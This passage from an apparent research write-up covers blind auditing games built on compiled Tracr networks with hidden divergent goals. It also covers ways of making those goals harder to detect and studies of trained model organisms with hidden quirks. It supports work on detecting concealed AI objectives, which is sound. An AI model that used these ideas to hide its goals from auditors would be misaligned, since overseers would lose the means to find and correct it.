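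Lžičař also used Tracr to compile two programs that check whether the current token is b and the previous one is a. One does this directly and the other in smaller steps, and their outputs agree on all 30 inputs of up to four tokens. At four intermediate steps, he removed the two directions in the residual stream that the compiler uses, then tried to reproduce the effect by scaling different pairs of directions. On inputs not used for the fit, the compiler's pair had a relative error below 10⁻¹⁵, while other labelled pairs had errors of at least 0.67.

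But the best of 500 random pairs did much better than the labelled alternatives, with errors between 0.009 and 0.058. At the programs' final outputs, all 500 matched the effect as well as the compiler's pair did. A tool that examines only the last layer of the five-node networks could have the same trouble, because the networks may differ little at that layer except in the move.

These programs don't search, and there seems to be no published example of a compiled search network with a divergent stored goal. The nearest cases are trained networks. Taufeeque and colleagues call their Sokoban player a model organism of mesa-optimization, a model that researchers can study as an example of the problem. Since training produced it, they had to work out its objective afterwards. The maze network that sometimes ignores the cheese and heads for the top-right corner has a competing goal, but nobody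 has shown that it searches.

### Playing an auditing game with the set

An auditing game would make the test blind. A red team builds the models, a blue team examines them without knowing the answers, and a judge checks that the blue team's success comes from its tool rather than a flaw in the experiment. Anthropic explains that its own game needed a model with a known objective to provide clear criteria for judging the final answers.

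The red team has a harder problem if the tool is supposed to detect search. It needs some models that search and some that don't, but if it trains them, it can't be sure which are which without a tool that already works. For example, a model that plays random chess moves doesn't need to search, but it might search anyway. With compiled networks, the red team can read the program to see whether a network searches, and it can use the table network as the example that doesn't.

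The blue team could ignore its tool and simply run the networks. Three prompts that start at A are enough to sort them into four groups:

| Prompt | Prompt goal | Stored vector | Merged matrices | Table | Mixed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exit D, gold E | B | C | C | C | C |
| exit E, gold D | C | C | C | C | B |
| exit and gold E, with edge B–E instead of C–E | B | B | B | C | B |

No prompt can distinguish the stored vector from the merged matrices, because both make the same moves on every graph. To test the tool on the other networks, the judge could give the blue team activations from the sweep but withhold the final moves.

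If the blue team knows that each design appears once, random guessing has a 1 in 120 chance of labeling all five correctly. The red team should still play several rounds with different stored goals, so that the blue team can't just learn to look for E.

### Making compiled networks less tidy

Any of these goals would be much easier to find than one in a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and that no two features share dimensions. The clean boundary around the search is also artificial. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against expecting trained networks to have an optimization module clearly distinct from the rest.

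The simplest disguise, which Lindner and colleagues suggest, is to rotate the activations so that features no longer line up with single dimensions. This would hide the goal from someone who reads one dimension at a time, but it should make little difference to a linear probe, which can use any direction.

They also compressed the model by freezing the compiled weights and training one matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions and translates it back for each layer. The letter counter worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. In a version with 8, the x marks and the running fraction mostly kept their own dimensions, while the letters a, b and c, which aren't needed for the task, disappeared.

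In the matched set, compression might therefore delete the exit slot from the four networks that don't use it, which would remove the test's decoy. Compression might also change how a network encodes its goal, as it seems to have changed an encoding in the sorting program.

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to imitate the internal steps of compiled ones. They patched activations between two runs of the compiled network, made the matching patch in the new network, and trained the new one to give the same output. This method still let parts of the new network that matched nothing in the original affect the output. A stricter version also patches those parts and penalizes any resulting change in the output.

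InterpBench contains 85 networks based on Tracr programs and one based on a circuit from GPT-2. In the 16 main networks, both kinds of patches gave the right output every time on validation data. Compared with the Tracr originals, these networks have weights distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks, and their circuits seem harder to find. On this benchmark, ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, beat a method that learns which parts of the network to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). The two methods had looked about equally good in earlier tests.

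A builder who trains a mixed circuit this way has to include some training prompts where the gold is not at the exit. Otherwise the new network could learn to read the exit instead of the gold, pass every patching test and no longer have a divergent goal.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on these small networks won't work on the most advanced language models. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious about compiled networks, because a method might rely on features that only real models have. Results from InterpBench support this caution. Its networks have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained so thoroughly to pass the patching tests. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, so those failures may come from the test networks rather than the methods.

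In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) put compiled algorithms into GPT-2-large, an existing language model. They trained it on each task while also training its residual stream to encode the compiled network's variables. A third part of the training kept its predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original model. For comparison, they trained other copies on the tasks without the compiled variables.

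| Task | Usual inputs, injected | Usual inputs, comparison | Longer inputs, injected | Longer inputs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checking that brackets balance | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| counting x's | 99.2% | 99.8% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| adding integers | 95.0% | 99.7% | 0.9% | 6.6% |

The longer inputs were three times the usual length for the first two tasks and four-digit sums for the third. Some of the tests on unusual inputs go beyond what the compiled programs can do, so not every failure means the injection failed. Adding noise to the injected variables hurt performance more than adding it in random directions, which suggests that the model uses those variables. But Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model doesn't keep the same variables on inputs very different from those in training.

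None of the three algorithms searches for a goal, but an injected mixed circuit could fail in a similar way. If the gold is at the exit throughout training, the test graph is also an unusual input. The model might go to neither the gold nor the exit, and the builder would no longer know the model's goal.

Most auditing research trains the hidden behavior directly into a language model, and the training method can affect the results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with quirks such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how well tools could detect the quirk still depended strongly on the method. A quirk was usually much harder to detect in a model trained to imitate the answers of another model that had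 it.

Szablewski and colleagues also made versions that got the quirk from an instruction in the prompt instead of from training, a contrast much like the one between a goal in the prompt and a goal in the weights. But the prompted versions showed the quirk in up to 12.5% of responses to unrelated prompts, compared with at most 1% for the trained models in the main results, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. A builder of compiled networks can avoid this problem by making the two designs' moves match exactly.

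An unrealistic model can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) reexamined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which translates activations into words. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They recommend checking that a test model shows the intended behavior, keeps the original model's abilities, and has natural-looking outputs and activations. A five-node network can pass only the first check, because it has no ordinary language model to resemble.
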